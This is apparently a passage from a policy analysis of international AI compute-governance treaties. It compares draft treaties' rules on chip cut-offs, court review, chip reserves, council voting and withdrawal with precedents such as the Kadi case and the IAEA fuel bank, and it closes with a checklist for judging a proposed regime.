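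Changes to the rules need an expiry date as well, since a sudden change can put companies that were obeying the old rules in violation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting regulators revise the limits quickly as algorithms improve, and notes that the European Commission can already update its own threshold without full parliamentary approval. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their treaty's technical body tighten the limits immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a good rule that drafters could also apply to emergency cut-offs.

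### Courts and the way back

A court can ask whether the authority had enough evidence and followed its own rules. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his assets in Europe frozen in 2001 after the UN listed him as a supporter of terrorism. He had seen none of the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the freeze violated his rights, and the UN removed him from its list in 2012.

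Seven years is far too long for a company that can't get chips, so the court should review a cut-off within a few weeks of it taking effect. Suppliers should store the undelivered chips until the court rules. Secret intelligence is a harder problem than delay. Judges could examine it in private, but some governments would rather lose a case than show it to them.

After the Kadi case, the UN strengthened an independent reviewer, the Ombudsperson, for people on its list of supporters of Al-Qaida. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the sanctions end after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep them or the matter goes to the Security Council. The default is therefore to lift sanctions, whereas snapback restores them by default.

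A country can also disable a court by blocking the appointment of judges. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few judges to hear cases. Judges on an AI court, like the inspectors, should therefore stay in office until their successors arrive.

None of the AI drafts goes this far. Miotti would have states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Article IV of the earlier MIRI treaty, in *If Anyone Builds It*, lets members appeal to the director or the council about excessive delays, though the director or council might well be responsible for them. The commentary in its Article XI, on dispute resolution, mentions the International Court of Justice, but only when describing what the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

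A state needs to know how to end its cut-off, even if it deserved it. The order could list a few conditions that inspectors can check, such as stopping a named training run, declaring all chip clusters and admitting inspectors for 60 days. Once the inspectors certified that the state had met them, deliveries would resume within two weeks unless four key-holders objected. The authority would lose some bargaining power, because it couldn't add new demands. A state could also meet the conditions, collect its chips and break the agreement again, so deliveries should come in instalments.

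The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a state that bombs a data centre to announce what would make it stop. The draft's article on disputes, which covers sanctions, has no similar requirement, so a government might know more clearly how to end the bombing than how to regain access to chips.

### Keeping the authority away from powerful AI

An authority that owned many chips could build a superior AI, which cutting off chips is supposed to make unnecessary. Miotti's proposed agency would enforce the limit on training and also research highly powerful AI. It could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and deployed safely. The agency would therefore judge whether its own research was good enough to end the moratorium, while everyone else was forbidden to catch up.

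Banning the authority from owning any chips would make inspections harder, because inspectors have to test models and tracking software, so a cap is more practical. With 1,000 H100s, the authority could run ordinary tests but would need 79 years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It could reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in only 29 days, however, so under that treaty inspectors should use members' monitored data centres instead. Scher and colleagues allow tests both there and at the technical body's own facilities, and their article on those tests sets no cap.

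### A reserve like the nuclear fuel bank

The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The reserve can hold 90 tonnes, roughly enough for one large reactor's core. Donors paid about $150 million to set it up and run it for 20 years, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. It is meant to let countries rely on imported fuel without fearing that a political dispute will shut down their reactors, so that they have less reason to build enrichment plants.

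A state can buy this fuel at the market price if its supply has failed, it can't get fuel elsewhere, and it has a comprehensive inspection agreement. The IAEA's head can release the fuel under criteria the board approved in advance, so a hostile majority doesn't get to vote on each request. No state asked for fuel in the bank's first five years, so the promise hasn't been tested in a real dispute. The bank may still be useful, since a reserve can reassure people without anyone using it.

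A reserve of chips could help members withstand a dispute with the denial authority. The group of states that needed 60% of its chips could hold out for 2.3 years, but it would need four years to build a memory industry. If the group has 1 million H100s, about 280,000 unused chips in storage would cover the remaining 1.7 years, at a cost of roughly $9 billion in 2025 prices. The stored chips would age, so the group would have to keep replacing them with newer ones.

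The reserve would help a defector just as much. Its 280,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 104 days. One solution is to lock the chips into small groups with slow outside connections, so that the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only enough outside bandwidth to answer users' questions. The paper suggests this would take only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access. A single group could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so grouping chips this way works much better with a higher limit than MIRI's.

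An AI treaty shouldn't copy the bank's rule that a state can't buy fuel while the IAEA's board is considering any problem with inspections in that state. With the same rule, a denial authority could block a critic's access to the reserve just by opening an investigation. A member should become ineligible only after a completed finding of a violation, which a court can review. The reserve's chips should also be in several countries that don't all follow the same ally, and the authority shouldn't own them.

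### What the AI drafts say about voting, leaving and ending

The two versions of the MIRI treaty give ordinary members very different amounts of power.

| Question | Earlier version, If Anyone Builds It | Later version, Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
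| How does it decide? | Usually by simple majority | By consensus |
| Who can recall the technical body's head? | Two-thirds of the council | Both founders together |
| What can other members do? | Elect ten council members and vote on policy and the budget | Suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years |
| How long does the treaty last? | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

The earlier version would be much easier to control. If all 15 council members voted, eight could order an inspection and ten could dismiss the head. The five permanent members would need one ally to protect a head whom everyone else wanted to remove. But the other members could not remove the permanent members from their seats.

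In the later version, either founder could protect the head for the rest of a four-year term, but a second and final term would need both founders' consent. Nobody else could remove the founders from the council, because amendments need only the council's consensus and the council may ignore suggestions. Scher and colleagues justify the small council by saying that fewer decision-makers can respond faster and that no agreement would work without both countries. They allow for more members, but the founders would choose them.

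Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would then have duties under the treaty but no vote.

Leaving wouldn't help an unhappy member much. Both versions require a departing state to surrender or disable its chips, which is sensible against a defector but would also apply to a member that left because the council was corrupt. Under both If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV* and the later version, a state that has left also remains a possible target of Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers that they did not adopt, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

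The treaty also lacks a clear way to end. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in making AI systems safe and strong controls on misuse, but they leave the details open and don't say who would judge whether the conditions had been met. Under the general voting rule, the council would decide, so either founder could keep the restrictions in force for decades after everyone else wanted to lift them. Either founder could also wreck the treaty by leaving, as the United States did with a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, but the other members have no practical way to end the authority's power.

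### A checklist for judging a proposed regime

Bad answers to the first three questions suggest that a regime will fail to stop defectors, and bad answers to the last four that its members won't be able to dismiss it.

1. Can inspectors report a violation by the most powerful member, and can that member block the response?
2. How much computing could a defector do between the inspectors' report and the cut-off? If the answer is more than the treaty's limit, the procedure is too slow.
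3. Do inspectors and judges stay in office when governments can't agree on their successors?
4. How many independent key-holders are left after counting each bloc as one?
5. What happens to an innocent member's chips if two key-holders don't respond?
6. Does a cut-off end unless someone renews it, and is renewal easy enough to keep a justified one in force for a year?
7. Can a member challenge a cut-off in court within weeks, and does the order say exactly how to restore supply?
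8. How long would the authority need to train a dangerous model on its own chips?
9. If members dismissed the authority tomorrow, would their chips and reserves last until they could restore supply without it?
10. Can a majority of members replace the governing council against its wishes?
11. Do countries that supply nothing have a vote that matters, and would a member that left because of abuse keep enough chips for its hospitals?
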